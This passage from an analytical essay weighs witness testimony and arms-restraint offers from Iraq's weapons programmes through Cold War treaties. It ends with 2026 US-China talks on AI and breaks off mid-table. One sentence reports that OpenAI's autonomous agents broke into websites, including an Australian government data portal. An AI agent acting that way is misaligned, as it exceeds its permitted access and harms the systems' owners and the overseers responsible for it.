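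Kamel was best known for exposing Iraq's deceptions about its biological weapons, according to FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*. President Bush invoked him in a speech making the case against Iraq in October 2002, according to Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed*. But Kamel had also said that Iraq had destroyed the weapons, which the public learned only when *Newsweek* obtained the transcript, less than a month before the invasion. He could not clarify what he had meant, because gunmen had killed him shortly after he returned to Iraq in 1996.

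The inspectors had good reasons for doubt. In *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*, their later chairman, Richard Butler, reminded Iraq's deputy prime minister that Iraq had denied until 1995 ever having had an offensive biological programme. Suppose an analyst in 1995 put the chance that Iraq had destroyed its stocks at only 0.2, and thought Kamel four times as likely to say it had if that was true than if it was false. Kamel's statement should have raised that chance to 0.5. The analyst would still have wanted more inspections, but could no longer have treated the weapons' existence as a fact.

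The witness whom American officials believed was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, codenamed "Curveball". He arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he was a chemical engineer who had worked on mobile factories for biological weapons. The Germans passed his story to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which shared it with the CIA. Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, reconstructs what went wrong:

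- The CIA worked from translations and did not meet Curveball before the war. The only American who did meet him was not sure that he was who he said he was.
- German intelligence refused to vouch for his information.
- The CIA's weapons analysts had already relied on him in an official estimate in October 2002, so they had a stake in his being right. They criticised colleagues who questioned him.

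The Germans had an even stronger reason to doubt Curveball. His former boss told them late in 2000 that Curveball was lying, according to Watching America's *I Lied to Free My Country* (2011). They kept him on their payroll anyway. Musings on Iraq's *Story of Curveball and Iraq's Mobile* (2011) adds that they gave him a house, a car and a monthly stipend, and gave his wife and children asylum.

On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used the story in a speech to the UN Security Council and said other sources had corroborated it. But Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, had asked colleagues what the weapons analysts had besides Curveball, and they had told him there was nothing.

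In 2011 Curveball admitted to the *Guardian*, in an interview reprinted by Common Dreams (2011), that he had invented the factories. He said he had wanted to bring down Saddam and was proud of it. That motive also deserves some scepticism, because by then it was more flattering to have lied for Iraqi democracy than for a house and a stipend. Drumheller, quoted in The Week's *Exposed*, doubted it too.

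The officials who handled Curveball also became unreliable witnesses. Drumheller said he warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone on the night before Powell's speech. Tenet remembered the call but said he had only asked for a phone number. Each man's version protects his own reputation. Drumheller's is probably closer to the truth, because other officials and e-mails written before the war give it more support.

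After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team headed by Charles Duelfer, searched for the weapons. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its main stocks in 1991 and had no mobile factories of the kind Curveball described. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild the programmes once sanctions ended. Because he had left no written plan, this conclusion relied heavily on aides who said they had understood his wishes from long association with him and a few spoken remarks. They were prisoners at the time and may have wanted to please their questioners or to blame Saddam.

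Iraqi records help explain why the government looked guilty. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraqi leaders had no good way out after years of lying. Admitting more would prove that they had lied and make an end to sanctions less likely, but the sanctions would also stay in place if they kept denying everything. Subordinates also did not always do what their leaders wanted, which is known as a principal-agent problem. According to the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar she gave, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, Iraqi officials behaved as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered them in August 1995 to cooperate fully. An outsider who saw a guard turn inspectors away could easily have mistaken the guard's fear or confusion for state policy.

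### Whom did people believe?

| Witness | Claim | Who believed it | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet health officials | Bad meat caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak | Some Western scientists | No |
| Pasechnik | Biopreparat hid a large weapons programme | The British and American governments | Yes |
| Alibek | He had helped to run that programme | Most Western experts | Yes, though some of his historical claims are doubtful |
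| Kamel | Iraq had concealed its past programmes | Nearly everyone | Yes |
| Kamel | Iraq had since destroyed the weapons | Few people in Washington | Yes |
| Curveball | Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories | The CIA's weapons analysts and the White House | No |

The American government accepted both the true and the false accusations in this table, and gave little weight to Kamel's statement that Iraq had disarmed. A handful of famous cases can't show how often defectors tell the truth. These cases do fit the asymmetry between the two errors, although in Iraq the invasion exposed the misplaced distrust. The Arms Control Association reports that a presidential commission concluded the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

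Better judgement of witnesses might not have prevented the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and the other that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Kamel's full account could have mattered a great deal if the first school is right, but if the second is right, officials would probably have looked for another source like Curveball.

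### What Soviet officials told their former enemies

Few people have questioned a former rival as systematically as John Hines. He had commanded an American company in Germany, then worked for about nine years among government analysts, where he found that both hawks and doves ignored how ambiguous their evidence was. When the Cold War ended, he went to Moscow to interview the people who had made or advised on Soviet strategy. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, which he and two colleagues wrote for the Pentagon, contains interviews with 22 Soviet officers, officials, weapons designers and analysts, and seven Americans, including two former secretaries of defence.

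The study by Hines and his colleagues found that American analysts had made three main mistakes. First, they exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly nuclear weapons deterred Soviet leaders. The Soviet Defence Ministry had concluded as early as 1968 that it could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. Second, the analysts underestimated the arms industry, which sometimes built more weapons than the armed forces wanted. Third, they underestimated the danger that Soviet leaders would strike first if they believed an American attack was about to begin.

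Hines (1995), *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis based on the same interviews, contains two findings that count against the view that the nuclear race was needless. Soviet strategists thought the nuclear balance could be stable only if one side was clearly superior, and for their own security they wanted to be that side. A government with that view might sincerely want safety and still refuse equal limits. Hines also found that the size of the Soviet arsenal depended mainly on the needs of the factories and relatively little on what the Americans did. If so, American restraint alone would not have slowed Soviet production much.

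Soviet designers mostly reacted to or copied American advances in new technology, such as missiles with several warheads, so an agreement not to develop a new kind of weapon might have had a better chance than one that closed existing production lines. Hines does not make this argument, which is an inference from how Soviet designers behaved during an arms race. Brezhnev also reportedly came to rely on Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who favoured arms control and opposed large investments in missile defence, and this gives the inference some further support.

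Hines knew that memories can be selective and self-serving. Where possible, he asked everyone the same questions, interviewed people separately and went back to check earlier answers. This was often difficult. Some witnesses distrusted him, and some did not want him to use a tape recorder, so parts of the record rest on notes or on the interviewer's memory. He could not check much of what they said against documents, because the important archives for the years after 1963 were closed.

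An apparent mistake by Vitalii Kataev, the arms adviser whose papers Podvig used, shows why dates matter. Kataev counted the highly accurate American MX missile among the threats of the 1960s. When Hines objected that the programme began in the 1970s, Kataev insisted that Soviet intelligence had come across the name possibly as early as 1963. If he was wrong, he had moved the threat back by about a decade, which would make a Soviet build-up in the late 1960s look like a response to a missile that did not yet exist.

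The witnesses also contradicted each other. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for Britain, had revealed that in the early 1980s Moscow ordered its agents abroad to watch for signs of an American nuclear attack, in an operation known as RYAN. Akhromeev called Gordievsky's account self-serving and false. He argued that the General Staff would not have shared its secrets with the KGB, and said that nobody had thought war imminent. But Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, remembered a period of tension unmatched since the Cuban missile crisis. Akhromeev's argument is a reason to doubt what Gordievsky said about the General Staff, but Gordievsky could still have known about the KGB's orders, some of which he later helped to publish.

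Loyalty probably affected some of the answers. Generals had reason to blame the arms industry for the size of the arsenal, but industrial managers also told Hines that the military often lost arguments over which weapons to build. That makes the finding more credible, although Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had commissioned the study, was not convinced. The witnesses were also speaking after their country had lost the Cold War. Hindsight could have made them more certain that nobody could win a nuclear war, or that they had never meant to start one.

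The group of interviewees was narrower than the number of names suggests. General Andrian Danilevich, who had directed the writing of a secret three-volume work on Soviet strategy, supplied about a third of the interview pages. He was unusually well informed, and his interviews are a valuable record of how the General Staff thought. They are weaker evidence of how Brezhnev would have answered an offer, because the General Staff would not have made that decision.

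### Weighing a witness

Five questions help in deciding how far to trust a particular statement. The table applies them to Kamel's claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons and to Curveball's claim about mobile factories. It includes only evidence that at least one Western government had by February 2003, because it is easy to tell which witness was honest once the answer is known.

| Question | Kamel | Curveball |
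|---|---|---|
| **Access:** did he see it or decide it himself? | Yes. He ran the weapons programmes and said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons | He said so, but the one American who met him doubted his identity |
| **Interest:** what did he gain by saying it? | Credit for disarming Iraq, though a claim that weapons remained would have been more useful against Saddam | Asylum and an income |
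| **Independence:** did anyone else confirm it separately? | Only the Iraqi government, which had often lied | His former boss denied it, and other reports were hearsay |
| **Timing:** how soon did he speak, and when did his knowledge end? | Four years after the events; he knew nothing about Iraq after 1995 | Within about two years of the accident he described |
| **Checkable details:** did they hold up? | Partly. He mentioned a burial site the inspectors had found, but his dates were confused | No. German intelligence had strong reason to doubt his story by the end of 2000 |

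Kamel does better than Curveball on access and interest, which matter most here. Curveball's only advantage is timing, and a fresh memory doesn't help if the witness is making things up.

The questions apply to each statement separately, because the same person can be reliable about one thing and not about another. Kamel told the inspectors he had taken no part in the regime's wrongdoing. Yet Fischer, in *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, describes him as a hard-liner responsible for the brutal repression of Shi'ites and Kurds, and says he was almost certainly lying when he denied having met the CIA. But his testimony about the weapons was true, and rejecting everything he said would have meant losing it.

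Kamel's most important claim about restraint was that the Iraqi government would never change and would return to its old policies. This was a prediction of what Saddam would do if outside pressure eased. Kamel had known him for years, so his opinion deserved some weight. But he had just announced that he would work to overthrow Saddam, and he could hardly have asked for foreign help while saying that Saddam might keep his word.

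## What happened when one side offered restraint or tried it?

Sometimes a government proposed restraint, or held back first, and its rival had to respond. These cases are the closest thing to an experiment, since witnesses can only guess how a rival would have answered when no offer was made. But nobody controlled the terms or the timing, and some governments made offers they expected the other side to refuse.

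### The Washington naval conference

Historians usually wait decades to read a rival's secret instructions to its negotiators. In 1921 American officials read Japan's within days.

The United States, Britain and Japan were then building battleships against one another. In November the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they scrap 66 large warships between them, start almost no new ones for ten years, and keep their fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. Japan wanted 7 rather than 6 because its naval planners thought they needed at least that to defend home waters against the American fleet.

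During the Washington naval conference of 1921, Herbert Yardley's American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. On 28 November Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States and to try for 6.5 tons of capital ships for every 10 American tons. If necessary, they could accept 6 in return for a promise that nobody would strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, held out for 6. Japan accepted in December, and the treaty of February 1922 included a freeze on many Pacific bases.

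Before they had to decide, American officials therefore knew that Japan preferred a 10:6 treaty to no treaty. They also had little reason to fear cheating, because a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide.

The Americans could not learn from the telegrams how long Japan would keep the treaty. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed two years later. Hughes may have shortened the treaty's life by using the telegrams to push Japan to the lowest ratio it would accept. A faction in the Japanese navy resented the ratio from the start, and Yardley gave it another grievance in 1931 by publishing an account of the codebreaking. Nobody can say whether a ratio of 10:6.5 would have lasted longer. The naval competition also moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number.

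### The Soviet proposals of 1955

On 10 May 1955, at United Nations talks in London, the Soviet Union accepted much of what the West had asked for. It agreed to Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the American, Soviet and Chinese armed forces. It no longer insisted on banning nuclear weapons before any country cut its army. It also proposed international observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to warn of a surprise attack.

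The American delegation did not take up the offer. In September it put a reservation on every position the United States had previously taken in the talks, including those Moscow had just accepted. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, argues that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms by May. He concludes from declassified American documents that Washington did not favour an agreement at the time, so the two governments were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race. Reassurance will not produce restraint if one side prefers the race.

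Other American records fit his conclusion. In June 1955 Eisenhower approved advice that halting hydrogen bomb tests would be in the country's interest only as part of a comprehensive agreement with safeguards. But the Americans also had a reasonable objection to the Soviet plan. The Soviets themselves admitted that inspectors might fail to find hidden nuclear weapons, so the plan's eventual nuclear ban would have depended on trust.

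It is less clear whether the Soviet leaders meant what they proposed. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Decade Under Khrushchev 1954-1964*, call the Soviet negotiating record from September 1954 to May 1955 "oscillation". Moscow accepted a plan for disarming in stages as a basis for talks, drifted back towards its old demands, then returned to the idea in May. But five days after making the proposals, it signed the treaty under which its troops left Austria, so it was willing to give up something that month. Because the Americans never explored the offer, the Soviet delegates never had to say how much freedom the observers would have.

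Khrushchev then cut his armed forces without an agreement. By his figures, they fell from about 5.8 million men in 1955 to 3.6 million in 1960. Soviet records later confirmed that the cuts were large and real. American officials gave them little weight at the time, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he would rather have Soviet soldiers standing guard than making atomic bombs.

Dulles had a point, because Khrushchev was replacing soldiers with missiles and wanted the men to work in the civilian economy. A cut that a government wants to make anyway is weak evidence that it would accept limits on the weapons it values most. But Western governments had long cited the size of the Soviet army as a reason to fear an invasion, and a leader planning one would hardly have sent two million men home. Khrushchev suspended the last round of cuts in July 1961, during the crisis over Berlin.

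### Offers designed to be hard to accept

The best-known American offer of 1955 was no easier for Moscow to accept. On 21 July, at a summit in Geneva, Eisenhower proposed that each country give the other a blueprint of its military installations and let the other photograph them from the air. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, thinks Eisenhower was sincere and would have welcomed Soviet acceptance. But Eisenhower knew that the Soviets had already located the main American bases, so the United States stood to learn much more, including information useful for choosing nuclear targets. A refusal would make Moscow look like the enemy of peace.

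The day before, Eisenhower had asked his wartime friend Marshal Zhukov whether inspecting large installations would be possible. Zhukov had agreed in principle, but Eisenhower had not mentioned aircraft. Khrushchev rejected the plan at the buffet after the meeting, saying that it would only confirm what the two intelligence services already partly knew, and Zhukov sided with him. The refusal shows that Moscow would not give up its secrecy for nothing, but Moscow might still have accepted a limit on weapons.

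In April 1970, at talks in Vienna on limiting nuclear forces, the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed a ban on missiles that carry several warheads. The United States had been testing such missiles since 1968 and was about to deploy them, while the Soviet Union was years behind.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Test flights | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
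| Deployment | Banned, with inspectors at missile sites | Banned, without inspectors |
| What the other side disliked | Moscow could never have developed the technology that Washington already had | Moscow could have caught up through testing, and Washington could not have checked the factories |

Each side rejected the other's lopsided terms. Neither refusal was surprising, so neither government learned much. Suppose a rival willing to accept restraint would agree to such terms with probability 0.10, and an unwilling one with probability 0.02. After a refusal, the estimated probability that the rival is willing falls only from 0.40 to 0.38. In the earlier example, the refusal of a balanced offer lowered it to 0.20.

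Washington would have learned more about Moscow's willingness to accept restraint by offering a ban on test flights without demanding inspectors, since each side could watch the other's missile tests from outside. It did not make that offer. Moscow might still have refused, because the Americans had already finished most of their testing. The best time to propose such a ban would have been before 1968, while neither side had tested the weapon.

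*Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) distinguishes American officials who wanted a serious attempt to limit multiple warheads, including Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, from colleagues who wanted to preserve the American lead. The lead did not last long. The Soviet Union deployed its own multiple warheads in 1974, on missiles large enough to carry many of them, and American officials then spent more than fifteen years trying to negotiate those missiles away. At the end of 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser in 1970, said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. His regret suggests that the United States misjudged its own interests, but it is not evidence that Moscow would have agreed to a fair ban.

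### The test moratorium of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. Eisenhower was angry about the timing and went ahead with his tests. He also had the laboratories add more, in case he decided to stop afterwards.

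That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a test ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October. All three countries then hurried through more tests. The last two Soviet tests came on 1 and 3 November, after the American deadline. Eisenhower overlooked them, and both sides stopped testing for almost three years.

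McDonnell is puzzled that Moscow made the offer, because the United States was ahead and a halt would have preserved its lead. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, told the president this, though the Pentagon thought a halt would hurt the United States. Khrushchev may have expected a refusal and a propaganda victory. But after Eisenhower accepted, Khrushchev stopped too, which is hard to explain if he had only wanted a refusal.

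The talks on a permanent ban soon ran into trouble over detection. In January 1959 Killian reported that, according to new American data, the smallest underground explosion the system could reliably detect was about 20 kilotons, not 5. Burr and Montford note that this was a mistake, but the Americans began asking for more monitoring and inspections. By February Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, was saying that Moscow would not sign an acceptable treaty and that the United States should now aim to avoid the blame. He added that the United States might never have started negotiating if it had known about the new data earlier.

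The number of inspections became the main obstacle. American officials at first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory and later considered accepting 6 or even 5, but Khrushchev would not go above 3. Many Americans took his resistance as a sign that he planned to cheat. In his memoirs he gave a different reason, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is plausible, because he had been boasting of missiles he did not have, but it is also a more flattering explanation than planning to cheat.

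If he was telling the truth, refusing inspectors was poor evidence of bad faith, because a side hiding its weakness may fear inspectors as much as a side hiding a weapon. Suppose a rival unwilling to accept restraint would refuse inspectors with probability 0.9, and a willing but weak one with probability 0.8. If the probability that the rival is willing starts at 0.40, a refusal lowers it only to 0.37.

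Meanwhile, both sides seem largely to have kept the halt without any inspectors. In April 1961 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to have tested in secret, because getting caught would have done it too much political damage. The United States had approved a few tiny experiments, each with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT. Even so, American officials grew more worried. Robert Komer, on President Kennedy's staff, wrote in May that the military case for testing was that the risk of secret Soviet tests would keep growing without it, not that the United States would gain much from it.

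In June 1961 Khrushchev met Kennedy in Vienna, threatened to cut off Western access to Berlin and insisted on no more than three inspections. Kennedy came home looking for a way to leave the talks and have Moscow take the blame. In July Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would test again that autumn, and Sakharov passed him a note objecting. Later that month Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, recommended preparing to resume US testing too. The Soviet Union tested first, on 1 September, and the United States followed two weeks later.

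Moscow had promised not to test as long as the United States and Britain did not, and it broke that promise when it resumed testing before either of them. The Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961) shows Khrushchev telling the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, five days later that Western threats had made the tests necessary. Washington had formally declared itself free to test at the end of 1959 and was preparing to do so. If the Americans had tested first, Soviet officials could have made a similar case that their rival could not be trusted.

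Two years later the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they could detect violations without entering each other's territory. The United States had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Khrushchev had called it deceptive. He kept rejecting a limited treaty until the late spring of 1963. By then he had been through the Cuban missile crisis and was quarrelling openly with China, which was still working on its first bomb. If negotiators had treated his answer in 1959 as final, they would not have reached the treaty.

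### Gorbachev stops testing

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union again stopped testing nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said the halt would last until the end of the year and continue if the United States joined it. President Reagan declined and instead invited Soviet experts to measure an explosion in Nevada.

American officials pointed out that Moscow had recently finished a busy round of tests, and they doubted they could detect small violations. They also said the United States had to test for as long as its security depended on nuclear weapons, an argument that ruled out a halt even with a rival everyone trusted.

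Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In the summer of 1986 he let American seismologists from a private organisation set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The two governments had argued for years about such monitoring stations in the earlier talks. The United States tested again on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed later that month.

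The Soviet Union had just finished testing, so it gave up little in the first few months of the halt, and a rival unwilling to accept restraint could have done the same for publicity. Each extension made that explanation less likely, because Soviet designers fell further behind while the Americans kept working. Gorbachev hoped to win over Western opinion, but he was also telling his colleagues that the Soviet Union was safe as long as it could retaliate, and that matching every American weapon would ruin the economy. Cameron quotes him making this argument to the Politburo in May 1987, when he had no Western audience.

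The Soviet Union was therefore probably willing to stop testing in 1985–87, but this was not a missed opportunity by Larson's definition, because the Reagan administration preferred testing to a mutual halt. The administration had no need to find out whether Gorbachev would keep his word, so its refusal is not evidence that he would have broken it.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. He also took bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not make his own depend on them. Eight days later Gorbachev promised to match most of them and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. The two governments had agreed to withdraw thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspectors.

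Both had unusual reasons to hurry. In August Soviet hardliners had held Gorbachev prisoner during a failed coup, and the republics were breaking away. American officials worried about who would control the Soviet arsenal, and Gorbachev had good reason to want small, portable weapons back in secure storage. The Soviet Union dissolved in December. A government in that position might have accepted almost any offer that made its weapons safer and required few sacrifices, so its answer is weak evidence of what Brezhnev would have said to the same proposal.

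The United States gave up little that it still needed. Its short-range weapons in Germany could no longer reach an enemy army, because the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved. If the other side had exploited Bush's restraint, it would therefore have done the United States very little harm. Without inspectors, neither side could properly check the other's withdrawals, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

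The withdrawals also show how misleading a refusal in negotiations can be. For six years the United States had refused to let a treaty restrict its sea-launched cruise missiles. Two months after signing a treaty that left them almost unrestricted, it took the nuclear-armed ones off its ships and submarines without asking for anything in return. The navy had mainly wanted to keep the conventional version unrestricted, and it wanted to be able to change its mind. A Soviet analyst might have concluded from the talks that it would never give up the nuclear-armed missiles.

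### One treaty, two aims

That treaty was START I, which the two governments signed in July 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks. It cut long-range nuclear weapons substantially, and its preamble committed both sides to strengthening "strategic stability". Many scholars have read the treaty as a sign that the superpowers had come to share an idea of how to make nuclear war less likely.

Cameron used archives and memoirs from both countries to compare what each side wanted when talks resumed in 1985 with what the treaty contained. He argues that the two sides used the term "stability" for competing aims. Moscow took it to mean that each side could always retaliate, so it wanted to restrict missile defences and accurate new weapons. Washington took it to mean mainly cutting the large Soviet missiles that could threaten American silos, while placing few limits on its own newer weapons.

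| Issue | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | Treaty, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | No new limits | New limits as a condition of any cuts | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Deeper cuts than for other weapons | No special cuts | Soviet force halved, from 308 to 154 |
| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allowed | Banned beyond a range of 600 km | Allowed; a bomber that could carry 20 counted as carrying 10 |
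| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Banned beyond a range of 600 km | Up to 880 nuclear ones each, outside the treaty's main limits and without verification |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Banned | Allowed | Allowed, with limits on numbers and movement |

The treaty officially limited each side to 6,000 warheads. An internal Soviet analysis estimated that, because of how the treaty counted bombers, the United States could deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union just under 7,400. Gorbachev knew how uneven the bargain was and complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". He signed because he thought such differences hardly mattered when either side could destroy the other. By 1991 he also badly needed Western money.

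Comparing the result with the opening positions may exaggerate the American victory, since negotiators often open with demands they expect to drop. Some Soviet diplomats also wanted to move away from heavy missiles in fixed silos, because an American attack could destroy them, so the apparent concession to Washington was partly a reform they already favoured.

Even so, the signatures alone are poor evidence of what either government was willing to do. The United States accepted cuts while keeping most of the programmes that worried Moscow. The Soviet Union accepted terms that a stronger government might have rejected, and Russian governments have since tried to revise them by asking for limits on missile defence and conventional weapons. Someone judging an untried agreement should therefore ask which terms the rival would have accepted, and whether it would still have accepted them after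 recovering its strength.

### "When we stop they build"

A remark by Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, is probably the best-known argument that Moscow would not have reciprocated restraint. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records his successor, Caspar Weinberger, quoting it to a Senate committee on 28 January 1981: "When we build they build. When we stop they build." Writers more often quote it with "cut" instead of "stop" and usually date it to Brown's 1979 testimony to Congress.

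The first half of the remark is almost no evidence about whether a rival would accept restraint, because a frightened rival also builds when the other side does. The second half is the important claim, and the historical evidence on it is mixed.

| Case | What the United States did | What the Soviet Union did | Does it fit the remark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, 1955–60 | Was already shrinking its forces after the Korean War | Cut more than two million men | No, though it built missiles instead |
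| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Stopped | Stopped, then resumed first | Partly |
| Long-range land-based missiles after 1967 | Stopped adding launchers but added warheads | Kept adding launchers until the mid-1970s | Yes, for launchers |
| Biological weapons after 1969 | Gave them up | Secretly expanded its programme | Yes |
| Nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Continued | Stopped for over 18 months | No; it held back while the Americans went on |
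| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Withdrew them | Promised to withdraw most of its own | No |

Brown could not have known about the last two cases, and the Soviet biological programme was still secret. He was probably thinking mainly of missiles and military budgets, where his remark was strongest. The United States held its land-based force at 1,054 missiles from 1967, while the Soviet Union overtook it and went on to about 1,600. But the Americans more than doubled their strategic warheads during the 1970s by fitting several to each missile, so their limit on missile numbers would not have reassured Moscow.

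The Soviet build-up was also slowing when Brown spoke. In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976. Spending remained very high, so the factories were still turning out missiles, but it no longer kept rising whatever the Americans did.

Moscow showed the least restraint where factories were already running or where it could hide its activity. It showed more with tests, which others could detect, and with soldiers and old weapons that it could do without. This pattern roughly fits the finding by Hines and his colleagues that the arms industry had great influence over what the country built. Moscow's response to American restraint in one kind of weapon was therefore a poor guide to its response in another.

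### Which offers do governments make?

The cases in this section are not a fair sample of all arms races. Officials avoid serious offers that they expect to fail, because a rejected proposal makes a leader look weak and gives his opponents something to attack. Hughes and Bush both acted when a good result already looked possible. Hughes called his conference when all three navies were expensive and unpopular with taxpayers, and Bush made his offer to a government that was already withdrawing from Eastern Europe and asking for aid.

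Suppose there are 100 races, and the rival would accept restraint in 40 of them. Governments can partly tell which rivals are willing, so they make offers to half of the willing rivals and a tenth of the unwilling ones.

| | Willing rivals | Unwilling rivals | Share willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races with an offer | 20 | 6 | 77% |
| Races without an offer | 20 | 54 | 27% |

The share of rivals willing to accept restraint would be much smaller in races where nobody offered it than in races where someone did. A historian who looked only at the offers would find most rivals willing, and might wrongly assume the same of the other races. Even so, there would be as many willing rivals in the races without offers as in those with them.

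Offers made for show distort the sample in the opposite direction. A government that wants to embarrass its rival will choose terms the rival is likely to refuse, as both governments had reason to do in 1970. If historians count these refusals like any others, rivals will seem less willing than they were. To correct for this, historians need to know what answer the offering government expected, which its files often show. In February 1959 the American negotiators expected a refusal and were planning how to avoid the blame, so what Moscow said to them that spring deserves less weight than its answer to Eisenhower the previous August.

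## What could show whether an AI rival would have held back?

The AI competition is still going on, so nobody can yet search its archives or interview its retired officials. But governments and laboratories are already producing the evidence that historians will use, and some of it will be lost unless someone preserves it.

A claim that an AI rival would have held back could mean that it would have accepted a limit on training systems above a certain size, on giving AI control over weapons, or on releasing a model before outsiders have tested it. People who call for a slowdown usually mean a limit on training more capable systems. By December 2026 neither the United States nor China had publicly offered the other such a limit.

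### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. After they discussed AI in Beijing in May, their governments agreed to hold formal talks on it, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). After their second meeting, in Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

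In Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders discussed keeping humans in control of AI. According to Rediff (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The Chinese account is vaguer. In Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, with no mention of a military agreement.

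Historians will have to compare the two governments' records even for meetings held in public view. In September, the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Asked about this, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied only that China respected the American wording, according to The Beijing News' *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found the same problem in the May summit, where both governments claimed to have agreed on "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. American and Soviet negotiators similarly meant different things by "stability" in the 1980s.

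None of these agreements limits what either country can build. A government that meant to keep racing would still want an incident channel, because an AI system could cause a crisis that neither side intended. OpenAI had already admitted that its autonomous agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that if something similar happened between the United States and China, it is unclear how either would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate.

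### How much does each statement reveal?

On 14 September 2026, a Reuters journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about calls for a slowdown from the heads of three American AI companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The journalist also mentioned Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026) gives Guo's full reply, which neither accepts nor rejects a slowdown. He said that everyone should promote the "open and inclusive development" of AI, and that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hinder good governance.

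That day Trump called the pressure on his administration to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In Shenzhen he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi gives up almost nothing by calling for cooperation, especially when he can expect Trump to refuse, but headlines such as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) made him look like the willing one.

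The table gives rough guesses at how likely a government would be to make each statement or take each action if it would accept a mutual, verifiable limit on training, and if it would not. As in the earlier examples, the observer starts with a 0.40 probability that the government would accept the limit.

| What happened | Probability if willing | Probability if unwilling | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it is willing |
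|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's spokesman avoids the question about a slowdown | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
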